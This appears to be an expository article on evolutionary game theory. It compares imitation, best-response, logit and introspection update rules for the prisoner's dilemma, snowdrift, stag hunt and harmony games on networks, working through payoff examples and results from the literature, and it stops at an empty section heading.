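# Imitation and its alternatives as strategy update rules in spatial social dilemmas

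## What is being modelled, and what is a strategy update rule?

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread or die out in a population whose members repeatedly play a game with one another. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to explain conflicts between animals. Economists, sociologists and physicists have since taken it up, often to ask why anyone cooperates when helping requires a sacrifice and others can enjoy the benefit without making one.

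In the simplest models, any player can meet any other. In network models, each player interacts only with a few fixed neighbours. Such a model needs a game, which determines what the players earn, and a strategy update rule, by which a player keeps or changes strategy after a round. The usual rule is pairwise imitation, in which a player compares payoffs with one neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Takesue (2026), in *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, still describes imitation as the most studied kind of updating. Under other rules, a player works out what a different action would earn, or checks only whether the current payoff is good enough. Some models combine imitation with one of these rules. People think about their choices at least some of the time, so a combined rule may describe them better than imitation alone. It is harder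 to establish whether what researchers have learned from imitation models still holds under a combined rule.

### Four games on one plane

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, describe the payoffs with only two free parameters, T and S. Mutual cooperation earns each player a reward of 1, and mutual defection a punishment of 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. This loses little generality, because the payoffs of any such game can be shifted and rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0.

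When T is above 1, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. When S is below 0, a cooperator facing a defector does worse than under mutual defection. Either condition makes the game a social dilemma. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 divide the plane, with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, into four squares, one for each game.

| Game | T | S | Outcome when everybody can meet everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
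| Harmony game | below 1 | above 0 | All cooperate |
| Stag hunt | below 1 | below 0 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift game | above 1 | above 0 | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | All defect |

Two flatmates with a dirty kitchen can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a cleaning session takes whoever does it 60 minutes and is worth 45 minutes to each of them. If both do a session, each comes out 30 minutes ahead. If only one does, that one loses 15 minutes and the other gains 45. Dividing these payoffs by 30 gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Each flatmate is 15 minutes better off not cleaning, whatever the other does, so neither cleans. In the textbook version, the police question two burglars separately. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives prison terms for this version that correspond to T = 2 and S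 = −1, the extreme corner of the square.

The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Szabó and Fáth give each hunter 3 for catching the stag, 2 for catching a hare while the other waits for the stag, 1 when both chase hares, and 0 for waiting for the stag alone. On the common scale, T = 0.5 and S = −0.5. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, but cooperating with one who doesn't brings the lowest payoff. Two students who can each hand in a safe solo project or work together on a better joint one face much the same choice.

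In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift that blocks the road. Getting home might add 3 to each driver's payoff and clearing the snow subtract 2, split equally if both shovel. A driver who shovels alone still gets 1, which is better than staying stuck. The rescaled payoffs are T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If shovelling alone subtracted more than getting home added, S would drop below 0 and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

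The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection in such a population, makes x change at the rate x(1 − x) times the difference between the two. In the harmony game cooperators are ahead at every x, and in the prisoner's dilemma defectors are. In the other two games the averages are equal at one interior point:

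x_e = S / (S + T − 1)

For both the drivers and the hunters, x_e is one half, but it is stable only in the snowdrift game. There the rarer strategy earns more, so cooperators increase when they make up less than half of the population and decrease when they make up more. In the stag hunt the more common strategy earns more, so the hunters all end up cooperating if more than half of them cooperate at the start, and all end up defecting if fewer than half do.

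Many lattice studies use the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which T is above 1 and S is 0. This game lies on the border with the snowdrift game, and T is its only free parameter.

### One simulation, step by step

Researchers mostly have to simulate games played on a network. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (Amaral and Javarone, 2017) uses a typical procedure.

1. Put 10,000 players on a square lattice and join opposite edges, so that nobody sits on a border and each player has the same number of neighbours, here four. Make half of them cooperators and half defectors, at random.
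2. Pick one player. That player plays the game with every neighbour, using the same action against all of them, and adds up the payoffs.
3. Let the player revise strategy by the update rule. If the rule compares payoffs with a neighbour, compute that neighbour's total in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as many times as there are players. This makes one Monte Carlo step, in which each player has on average one chance to revise.
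5. Continue for 1,000 to 10,000 Monte Carlo steps, until the share of cooperators settles. Average it over the last 1,000, and do the whole thing again from 10 to 50 different starting arrangements.

Other teams use different settings. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses 40,000 players and includes a small chance of random mutation at each revision. Takesue discards the first 20,000 Monte Carlo steps before measuring. Run length can determine the result. Roca and colleagues set aside part of an earlier survey of the same games because its runs were more than ten times too short for the population to settle.

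The network affects the outcome because step 2 sums each player's payoffs. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate collects 4, while a defector with one cooperating neighbour collects only T. Clustered cooperators can therefore earn more than the defectors around them, even though a defector does better in any single encounter between the two. Researchers call the survival of cooperators in this way network reciprocity.

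Step 2 also assumes that players revise one at a time. Under synchronous updating, all players revise at once, based on the same round. Szabó and Fáth consider synchronous updating suitable for species with distinct seasonal generations, and one-at-a-time revision more suitable for people, who mostly change their minds independently. The two schemes can produce quite different spatial patterns. In 1993, Huberman and Glance took a lattice on which cooperation had survived under synchronous updating, switched to one-at-a-time revision, and found that cooperation vanished. However, they tested only one value of T, and several later studies found that the effect occurs only in particular cases.

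### Pairwise imitation in numbers

Under pairwise imitation the revising player picks one neighbour at random and looks at the difference d between the neighbour's total payoff and the player's own. The player then copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/K))

This is the Fermi function from statistical mechanics. K is the noise. Many authors instead report the inverse of K, the intensity of selection β.

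In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.4, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. Suppose one of those cooperators has three cooperating neighbours of its own and so earns 3. If the defector picks this cooperator, d is 0.2. With K = 0.1, a value that Amaral and Javarone describe as widely used, the probability of copying is then 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The defector picks this neighbour only one time in four, so the chance that it picks and copies it in a given revision is about 0.22. If the cooperator is revising instead and observes the defector, d is −0.2, and the cooperator still switches with probability 0.12, even though the defector earns less. With K = 1 the two probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45, both close to one half. As K approaches 0, the probability of copying a better earner approaches 1 and the probability of copying a worse one approaches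 0.

The noise parameter K is meaningful only relative to the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K, so two studies with the same K are not equally noisy if one sums payoffs over four neighbours and the other over eight.

Copying a neighbour who already uses the same strategy changes nothing. Strategies therefore change only where cooperators and defectors are neighbours, and once everyone uses the same strategy, imitation can produce no further change.

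### Sorting the rules

Most of the rules in use can be distinguished by whose payoffs the player needs to know and by whether the rule can produce a strategy that nobody in the neighbourhood is using. Szabó and Fáth call rules that can do this innovative. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) sort rules by much the same two properties in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| Family | What the player does | Payoffs the player must know | Innovative? |
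|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise imitation | Compares payoffs with one random neighbour and may copy that neighbour | Own and one neighbour's | No |
| Unconditional imitation | Copies the best-earning neighbour whenever that neighbour earns more | Own and all neighbours' | No |
| Death-birth rule | Adopts a strategy from the neighbourhood, possibly the player's own, with chances in proportion to payoff | Own and all neighbours' | No |
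| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour, whatever anyone earns | None | No |
| Expectation-based updating | Compares the present payoff with what another action would earn if the neighbours did not change | Own, actual and hypothetical | Yes |
| Aspiration rule | Changes strategy when the payoff falls below a satisfactory level | Own | Usually |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeats actions that have paid well and drops those that have not | Own, from past rounds | Yes |
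| Moody conditional cooperation | Cooperates with a probability that depends on how many neighbours cooperated and on the player's own last action | None | Yes |

With only two strategies, innovation means switching to the strategy that none of a player's neighbours use. A cooperator among four cooperators cannot do this under pure imitation, because there is no defector to copy. Under an expectation-based rule, the same player compares its current payoff of 4 with the 4T it would earn by defecting, and probably defects if T is above 1. Expectation-based updating is myopic best response without noise and the logit rule with noise. Random mutation can also bring back a lost strategy, but Amaral and Javarone distinguish it from innovation because a mutation happens by chance and is not part of how the player decides.

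Aspiration rules can usually introduce new strategies, because a dissatisfied player may switch to any available strategy. Some modellers instead have the player copy another player, in which case no new strategy can appear.

An imitator must find out what others earn but does not need to understand the game at all. Under an expectation-based rule such as myopic best response, a player can ignore others' earnings but must know the game's payoffs, see what every neighbour is doing and work out what the alternatives would earn. Aspiration rules are the least demanding, because a player only needs to compare their own payoff with a standard.

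Modellers can also combine families. In a mixed rule, a single player uses rules from two families, either choosing between them at random or applying them in sequence. In a mixed population, different players use rules from different families. Takesue lists combinations of imitation with aspiration, conformity, reinforcement learning and the logit rule. If either rule is innovative, so is the combination, and a population whose players all have the same strategy can still change.

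### Why the choice of rule matters

The update rule generally has little effect on the final outcome in a well-mixed population, but Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) stress in *Evolutionary game theory* that it can decide the outcome on a network. They attribute one well-known contradiction, over whether a lattice helps or harms cooperation in the snowdrift game, to two teams using different kinds of imitation.

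Imitation became central to these models through biology. In the Moran process, a standard model of asexual reproduction, an individual produces a copy of itself with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces another individual. Formally, this is the same as one player adopting another's strategy. *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (2010) describes the move into economics and social science as replacing offspring with imitation. This is convenient because the same equations then cover both genes and habits, and *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* (2018) names this equivalence as one of the main motives for imitation-based models.

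Payoff comparison in bacteria requires no assumption about psychology, because the fitter ones leave more descendants, but in people it requires assumptions about what they can see and what they respond to. Cimini and Sánchez object that people in social and economic life often know what others do but not how much those others gain from it. *Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) takes the opposite view, that imitation is popular because it realistically models both human behaviour and biological systems.

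The experimental evidence for imitation is mixed. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, which favours reinforcement learning, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that imitation can account for about 62 per cent of strategic choices in behavioural experiments, leaving the rest unexplained. The 62 per cent is weaker evidence for imitation than it appears, because with only two actions available, a player who switches for another reason will often match a successful neighbour by chance. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, avoided this problem by running the same lattice game with and without a display of the neighbours' earnings. Players who could see the earnings tended to imitate neighbours who were doing better, and more so when the gap was wide, but the overall level of cooperation did not differ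 significantly between the two versions.

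## What does imitation predict, and how much depends on the kind of imitation?

Most imitation models on networks descend from one that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Their players sit on a square lattice and play the weak prisoner's dilemma with the eight players around them. Then all players update at once by unconditional imitation, each copying its best-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more. Cooperators die out in a well-mixed population whenever T is above 1, but on the lattice they survived over a wide range of T. Nowak and May attributed this to clusters in which cooperators mostly meet one another.

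### At the edge of a cluster

On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each border cooperator has two cooperators beside it, three behind it and three defectors in front, so it earns 5 + 3S, or 5 in the weak prisoner's dilemma. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, or 4.5 when T = 1.5. The defector's best-earning neighbour is therefore a cooperator, and the whole front row of defectors switches in the same round. The border cooperators keep cooperating because the cooperators right behind them earn 8.

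The border advances as long as 5 + 3S > 3T, that is, T − S < 5/3. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, cooperators gain ground along straight borders up to T of about 1.67.

Defectors spread in other places. A single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 8T, more than anybody nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it. The original defector then has only defecting neighbours and earns 0. Defectors lose cooperators to exploit as they spread, whereas a cooperator gains a partner when a neighbour copies it.

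### The objection about timing

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance objected that Nowak and May's model has all players revise their strategies at once, though social systems seldom have a global clock. Starting with one defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators, they reproduced Nowak and May's shifting symmetrical patterns when players revised simultaneously. But when players revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations, and the same happened from any start with at least one defector. They also let players act on out-of-date scores, and found that longer delays left more cooperation in the end.

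Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results also held in continuous time. The same was true when they scattered the players at random in two or three dimensions and when chance partly determined who won a site.

Roca and colleagues later compared the two timings across the whole range of T and S. Under the replicator rule, a common imitation rule, the outcomes were virtually identical. Under unconditional imitation, they differed mainly in the corner of the snowdrift square where S is below about 0.3 and T is above 5/3, which includes Huberman and Glance's game.

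### Four ways to imitate

The choice of imitation rule matters a good deal more than timing. Take again the defector from the earlier example, with T = 1.4 and four neighbours, who earns 2.8. Let its two cooperating neighbours earn 3 and 2, and its two defecting neighbours 1.4 each. The chance that this player becomes a cooperator at its next revision depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the player does | Chance of becoming a cooperator |
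|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule, K = 0.1 | Picks a random neighbour, and usually copies a better earner but sometimes a worse one | 0.22 |
| Replicator rule | Picks a random neighbour, and copies only a better earner, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference | 0.01 |
| Moran or death-birth rule | Chooses among its own and all its neighbours' strategies, with chances proportional to payoff | 0.47 |
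| Unconditional imitation | Copies the best earner, if that neighbour earns more | 1 |

Under the replicator rule, the probability of copying a better-earning neighbour is the payoff difference divided by the largest difference that the game and the number of neighbours allow. That maximum is 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 here, so a player who picks the better-earning cooperator copies it with probability 0.2/5.6, or about 0.04. Players change strategy slowly and never copy a neighbour who earns less. In a large well-mixed population, the rule reproduces the replicator equation, so it is the natural choice for isolating the network's effect.

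Under the Moran rule, the player in the example divides the sum of the cooperators' payoffs, 3 + 2, by the total of all five payoffs, 10.6. Payoffs can be negative in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, so Roca and colleagues first add a constant to all of them. The constant makes the payoffs proportionally more alike, which weakens selection.

### The whole plane of games

Roca and colleagues simulated these rules on a 41 × 41 grid of T and S values, with 10,000 players and 100 runs for each combination. To compare the rules, they averaged the final share of cooperators over each game's square. For a well-mixed population that starts with half of its members cooperating, this cooperation index is 1 in the harmony game, 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and one half in each of the other two games.

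They used lattices with four, six and eight neighbours per player. They also ran every game on random networks in which each player had the same number of neighbours as on the lattice. Without this control, an effect of having few, fixed partners could pass for an effect of space. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, cooperation changed as follows relative to a well-mixed population:

| Rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game | Prisoner's dilemma |
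|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Large rise | Smaller fall | Almost no change |
| Moran | Small rise | Little change | Almost no change |
| Fermi, low noise | Much as under the replicator rule | Much as under the replicator rule | Much as under the replicator rule |
| Unconditional imitation | Rise to almost full cooperation | Marked rise | Marked rise |

The harmony game always ended in cooperation. Only unconditional imitation made a substantial difference in the prisoner's dilemma, the game for which network reciprocity is best known. Under the other rules, cooperators persisted in the weak prisoner's dilemma when T was close to 1, but this region is only a thin strip along the edge of the square.

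Lattices and random networks gave much the same results with four neighbours but differed with six or eight, because only then do a player's neighbours on the lattice tend to be linked to each other. The clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of the same player are also linked, is 0 on the four-neighbour lattice, 0.4 with six neighbours and about 0.43 with eight. Small-world networks, in which Roca and colleagues rewired a few links at random but kept most of the triangles, produced almost the same outcomes as the lattices. Their review also describes networks of tightly knit groups joined by only a few links, which have plenty of triangles but behave like the four-neighbour lattice. For cooperation to spread along triangles, they have to overlap throughout the network.

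### Why the stag hunt gains and the snowdrift game loses

Players on a network face the share of cooperators among their own neighbours, which varies from place to place, whereas players in a well-mixed population all face the population average.

Roca and colleagues show in detail a stag hunt with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65. Its interior equilibrium x_e is 0.65, so a well-mixed population that starts with half its members cooperating ends in defection. On the eight-neighbour lattice, under the replicator rule, the same start led to full cooperation. About one player in seven begins with at least six cooperating neighbours by chance. A cooperator with that many earns at least 4.7, whereas a defector with six earns 3.9. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappear early, and those with many convert the defectors next to them. Because the lattice contains many triangles, a new convert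 is usually linked to several of the cooperators around the player it copied, so it too has many cooperating neighbours and can convert others.

In the snowdrift game, the same tendency to cluster reduces cooperation. Here x_e is stable, and the local share of cooperators settles there. If cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than the average player does, the local share reaches x_e while the population's share is still below it. Clusters break up early because a few cooperators together raise the payoff of the defectors around them more than their own, so this loss of cooperation is smaller than the gain in the stag hunt.

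Unconditional imitation also involves no chance, so borders advance a full row at a time and the calculation for a straight border determines the outcome for the whole lattice. With eight neighbours, a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to start the advance when T − S is below 5/3. A large random population nearly always contains such a block, so it makes little difference whether a third or two thirds of the players cooperate at the start. Under the replicator rule, the borders become ragged, no single shape determines the outcome, and the initial share of cooperators matters.

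An earlier survey of the plane, Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), largely agrees with Roca and colleagues about how the way players imitate matters, although they present their findings as a refutation of it. Hauert reported that space helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma in a small but important range, and that results on square lattices are almost independent of the lattice's update rule, which meant only whether players revise their strategies together or in turn. The study treated the way players imitate separately. The more chance entered into imitation, the smaller the gain in the prisoner's dilemma became, until cooperators could hardly persist under a rule like Moran's. The details for such rules are less reliable, since Roca and colleagues considered these runs, at 48 generations each, too short.

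### The snowdrift contradiction

In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. This was unexpected because Nowak and May had found that a lattice greatly helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, which is less favourable to them than the snowdrift game. Hauert and Doebeli varied T from 1 to 2 and set S to 2 − T, so that the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population would settle at 2 − T. On an eight-neighbour lattice, the share was higher than this only when T was low.

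They attributed the result to the shape of the clusters. In the snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form small threads instead of the compact blocks that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, shows both patterns developing.

Roca and colleagues doubted that this could be the whole explanation. The weak prisoner's dilemma lies on the border between the two games, and the payoffs and equilibria change continuously across that border, so the benefit to cooperation that Nowak and May found should extend to neighbouring snowdrift games. But the studies used different update rules. Nowak and May used unconditional imitation, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule. Killingback and Doebeli also used unconditional imitation, and they found in 1996 that a lattice helps cooperation in the hawk-dove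 game, which is equivalent to snowdrift.

The contradiction disappeared when Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules. Each rule gave a similar pattern in the two games, with more cooperation at low T and no such benefit at high T. In Hauert and Doebeli's series of snowdrift games, the lattice switched from increasing cooperation to reducing it at T of about 1.15 under the replicator rule and about 1.7 under unconditional imitation. A third team, using myopic best response, found the reverse of Hauert and Doebeli's pattern, with the lattice reducing cooperation at low T and increasing it at high T.

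### Benefits, costs and the number of neighbours

Simulations show that the update rule matters, but they don't give a formula for when cooperation wins. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki and Nowak derived formulas by assuming weak selection, meaning that the game only slightly influences who copies whom. In their model, every player has the same number of neighbours, k, with k greater than 2.

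The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c to give each neighbour a benefit b. On the common scale, T is b/(b − c) and S is −c/(b − c). The two flatmates are an example. Cleaning takes a net 15 minutes from whoever does it and gives the other 45, so b/c is 3.

Ohtsuki and Nowak compare the following rules:

- **Death-birth.** A random player gives up its strategy, and the neighbours compete to fill the place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Cooperators win if b/c > k. Unlike the Moran rule above, this version leaves out the player's own strategy.
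- **Proportional imitation.** The player's own strategy competes on the same terms as the neighbours'. Cooperators win if b/c > k + 2.
- **Pairwise comparison.** This is pairwise imitation with the Fermi function. Defectors win however large b/c is.

The difference comes from who competes with whom. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector. Clustering brings the cooperator a benefit b from another cooperator, but the cooperator also gives a benefit b to its rival. The two benefits cancel in the equation, leaving only the costs. Under death-birth updating, two neighbours of the same vacant site compete. They are two steps apart and usually not linked, so less of a cooperator's help goes to its rival. Clustering is easier when k, the number of neighbours, is small, so the threshold rises with k.

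Ohtsuki and Nowak show that moving any of the four games onto such a network has the same effect as keeping the population well-mixed and changing the payoffs. In the notation used here, S becomes S + Δ and T becomes T − Δ, with

Δ = (1 + S − T) / (k − 2) under pairwise comparison, and

Δ = (k + 1 + S − T) / ((k + 1)(k − 2)) under death-birth updating.

Roca and colleagues restate these results with the formulas for death-birth and proportional imitation exchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma, 1 + S − T equals −2c/(b − c) in terms of costs and benefits, so under pairwise comparison Δ is negative and the network makes the dilemma harsher. With four neighbours each, the formulas give these outcomes for the games introduced earlier:

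| Game | Well-mixed | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with b/c = 5 | All defect | All defect | All cooperate |
| Flatmates, b/c = 3 | All defect | All defect | All defect |
| Snowdrift drivers | 50% cooperate | 50% cooperate | 90% cooperate |
| Stag hunters | All cooperate if more than 50% do at the start | All cooperate if more than 50% do at the start | All cooperate if more than 10% do at the start |

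Under pairwise comparison, the network raises cooperation if getting home is worth more than one and a half times the work of shovelling, and lowers it if getting home is worth less than that. The drivers are exactly at this threshold, which corresponds to T = 1.5 in Hauert and Doebeli's series. Under death-birth updating, networks always raise cooperation in the snowdrift game.

The formulas use an approximation that ignores short loops, including the triangles behind the lattice results. They apply best to large random networks, although Ohtsuki and Nowak report that simulations on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours also agreed with the thresholds if k stands for the average. The formulas also assume weak selection, which is restrictive. Roca and colleagues used the Fermi rule on an eight-neighbour lattice and found that the network mattered less and less as they reduced β from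 10 to 0.1. Its effects on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game also became more symmetrical, as the pairwise formula implies. The robust benefit for the stag hunt therefore depends on players responding fairly strongly to payoffs.

### One family of imitation rules

Death-birth updating and pairwise comparison look like different mechanisms, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, turn them into settings of a single rule. A revising player sees the strategies and payoffs of s randomly chosen neighbours. The player gives weight θ to its own fitness and divides the remaining weight equally among the neighbours it sees. It copies neighbour j with probability

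(1 − θ)F_j / ((1 − θ)ΣF + θsF_i)

where F_i is the player's own fitness and ΣF is the total fitness of the neighbours it sees. Death-birth updating has θ = 0 and s = k. Proportional imitation has s = k and gives the player's own fitness the same weight as each neighbour's. Pairwise comparison has s = 1 and θ = 1/2.

Under weak selection in a large population, their condition for cooperation simplifies to

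b/c > k + 2θs(k − 1) / ((1 − θ)(s − 1))

The second term is the amount by which attending to one's own payoff raises the threshold. It is zero when θ is 0, and the threshold is then k whether the player sees two neighbours or all of them. If players weigh their own payoff like any other, the threshold falls as they see more neighbours. With k = 4, it is 10 for players who see two neighbours, 7 for three and 6 for all four. For players who see only one, the denominator is zero and no ratio is high enough.

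Wang and colleagues attribute this to the same two kinds of competition. A player's own strategy competes with those of its neighbours, one step away, which favours defectors. If the player gives up its strategy, the neighbours it sees compete with each other, two steps apart, which can favour cooperators. Raising θ gives more weight to the one-step competition. With s = 1, the player sees only one neighbour, so the two-step competition cannot occur. As θ approaches 1, the outcome approaches that of a well-mixed population.

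They also studied public goods games, in which each player and its neighbours contribute to a common pot and share the enlarged total. They report a reversal on networks with few triangles, where cooperation does better if players rely more on their own payoff and see fewer neighbours. But by their formula, the reversal can occur only in populations smaller than (k² + k + 2)/2, which is 11 players when each has k = 4 neighbours, so it matters little for lattices of thousands.

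### Copying from successful groups

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, consider players who belong to several overlapping groups and play a public goods game in each. A revising player first picks one of its groups and then somebody in that group. Either choice can depend on success or be random, and the results differ sharply:

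| Choice of group | Choice of member | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| By the group's average fitness | Random | Lowest threshold of all |
| By the group's average fitness | By individual fitness | Can help, but less |
| Random | By individual fitness | Never helps |
| Random | Random, followed by a comparison of payoffs | Never helps |

Copying the fittest member of the fittest group supports cooperation less well than copying anyone in that group. A likely reason is that groups do well when they contain many cooperators, but within any group a defector receives the same share of the pot as a cooperator while contributing nothing. Choosing a successful group therefore leads players towards cooperators, but then choosing its most successful member leads them back towards defectors. More overlap between groups lowers the threshold for cooperation further.

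These results also assume weak selection. They extend the finding about pairwise comparison to group settings, where comparing one's own payoff with a random fellow member's still never favours cooperation.

### What another rule would have to reproduce

These are the main qualitative results for imitation, with the rules for which each one holds:

| Result | Holds for |
|---|---|
| A strategy that has died out never returns | All imitation rules |
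| Cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than they would in a random arrangement | All the rules compared here |
| Lattices with many triangles raise cooperation in the stag hunt | All the rules compared here, but weakly under the Moran rule and less as selection weakens |
| Lattices lower cooperation over much of the snowdrift game | Some: the replicator rule and the Fermi rule with low noise, but not unconditional imitation |
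| Lattices sustain cooperation in a large part of the prisoner's dilemma | Only unconditional imitation |
| Under weak selection, cooperation wins if b/c is high enough relative to the number of neighbours | Some: death-birth updating and other rules that compare at least two neighbours, but not pairwise comparison |
| The starting share of cooperators hardly affects the outcome of the stag hunt on a lattice | Only unconditional imitation |

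## How does a player update from expected payoffs?

Under expectation-based rules, players work out what another action would earn them against their current neighbours. Imitators instead judge a strategy by what a neighbour earns with it. This can be misleading on a network, because those earnings also depend on who the neighbour's own neighbours are. For example, a defector who copies a cooperator at the edge of a cluster adopts the cooperator's strategy but still plays against its own neighbours.

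### Best response

Suppose n of a player's k neighbours cooperate. The player earns n + (k − n)S by cooperating and nT by defecting, so the gain from cooperating instead of defecting is

g = n(1 − T) + (k − n)S

Under myopic best response, the player cooperates if g is positive and defects if it is negative. In a game with two actions, the player therefore only needs to know T and S and to count the cooperating neighbours. The games from the earlier sections give the following values of g on a four-neighbour lattice:

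| Game | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmates (T = 1.5, S = −0.5) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.5, S = 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Stag hunters (T = 0.5, S = −0.5) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Snowdrift drivers (T = 1.5, S = 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The hunters do best by choosing the same action as most of their neighbours, and the drivers do best by choosing the other action. When g is 0, both actions are best responses, and the usual convention is to pick one at random.

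Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) explain in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* that best response is myopic because players reply only to what their neighbours did in the previous round, without considering how the neighbours will react. Szabó and Fáth doubt that people in complicated situations know what everybody around them is doing, or even what all their own options are. According to Roca and colleagues, most economic studies nevertheless use best response, while physicists use it less, partly because it is harder to treat analytically.

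Best response also goes wrong if everybody revises at once. When all the drivers defect, each has g = 2, so they all cooperate in the next round. Each then has g = −2, so they all defect again. To prevent this oscillation, Roca and colleagues let each player revise with a probability of only 0.1 per round.

### The logit rule

Under the logit rule, players choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/K), where the payoff is what the action would earn against the neighbours' current actions. With two actions, this simplifies to the Fermi function used for pairwise imitation, except that d is the player's payoff after switching minus their current payoff. A player in a stag hunt with three cooperating neighbours earns 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, so they cooperate with probability 0.88 if K is 0.5 and almost certainly if K is 0.1. As K approaches 0, the logit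 rule becomes myopic best response.

The terminology varies. Amaral and Javarone list Glauber dynamics, myopic logit rule and even myopic best response as names for the noisy rule. *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics* (2019) contrasts social learning with counterfactual thinking, in which people consider how a different choice would have turned out.

K can represent things other than mistakes. According to Szabó and Fáth, the same formula describes fully rational players whose payoffs contain a random part the modeller cannot see, or who must spend resources to learn about their options. In *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, Szabó and Borsos (2015) offer another interpretation, that K measures the risk players accept in the hope of finding something better in the long run. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat the inverse of K as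 a proxy for rationality, which is a narrower reading than the formula requires.

### Introspection dynamics

Marta Couto, Stefano Giaimo and Christian Hilbe presented introspection dynamics in 2022 as a simple model of counterfactual learning. Each update has three steps:

1. Pick a player at random.
2. Pick one of the player's other available actions at random, and work out what it would have earned if nobody else had acted differently.
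3. Let the player adopt this action with the probability that the Fermi function gives for the payoff difference.

Introspection is identical to the logit rule if there are only two actions, because the player has just one alternative to consider. The rules differ when there are more actions, since a logit player has to evaluate all of them, whereas an introspective player compares just two.

*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which this random search matters. Two travellers each claim a whole amount from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. If not, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2, and the other receives the lower claim minus 2. The best response is to claim 1 less than the other traveller, so two best responders undercut each other until both claim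 2. Suppose instead that two introspective travellers both claim 50, and one considers claiming 90. This would bring 48 instead of 50, and with K = 1 the traveller accepts this loss with probability 0.12. If the traveller switches, the other earns 52 and would earn more with any higher claim. Ramírez and colleagues found that introspective players can reach high claims in this way over a wide range of noise levels.

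Introspection suits populations whose members differ because, as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) puts it, players can consider whether a strategy will work for them and not just for somebody else. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* makes the same case for players who have different partners. The argument also applies to players on a network, who have different partners even when they all have the same payoffs and number of neighbours.

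The rule is also easier to analyse. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) uses introspection because, unlike pairwise imitation, it lets one calculate how often each of the four outcomes occurs at any noise level in a game between two players with two actions each. The two flatmates are an especially simple case because each gains 0.5 by not cleaning, whatever the other does. With K = 0.5, each therefore cleans with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, independently of the other. Both clean 7 per cent of the time, neither cleans 53 per cent of the time, and exactly one cleans 39 per cent of the time.

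This independence holds in every additive game, meaning a game in which the gain from switching does not depend on what the others do. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) credits the result to Couto and Saptarshi Pal. In the prisoner's dilemma on a network, where a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour a benefit b, a player with k neighbours saves kc by defecting, wherever the cooperators are. Neither clustering nor b can therefore affect anyone's decision. Under death-birth updating, by contrast, cooperators win if b/c is greater than k. *The Cooperation Ceiling* gives the general principle that a parameter has no effect on introspection dynamics if it does not affect the difference between a player's payoffs from different actions.

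### Three meanings of "expectation"

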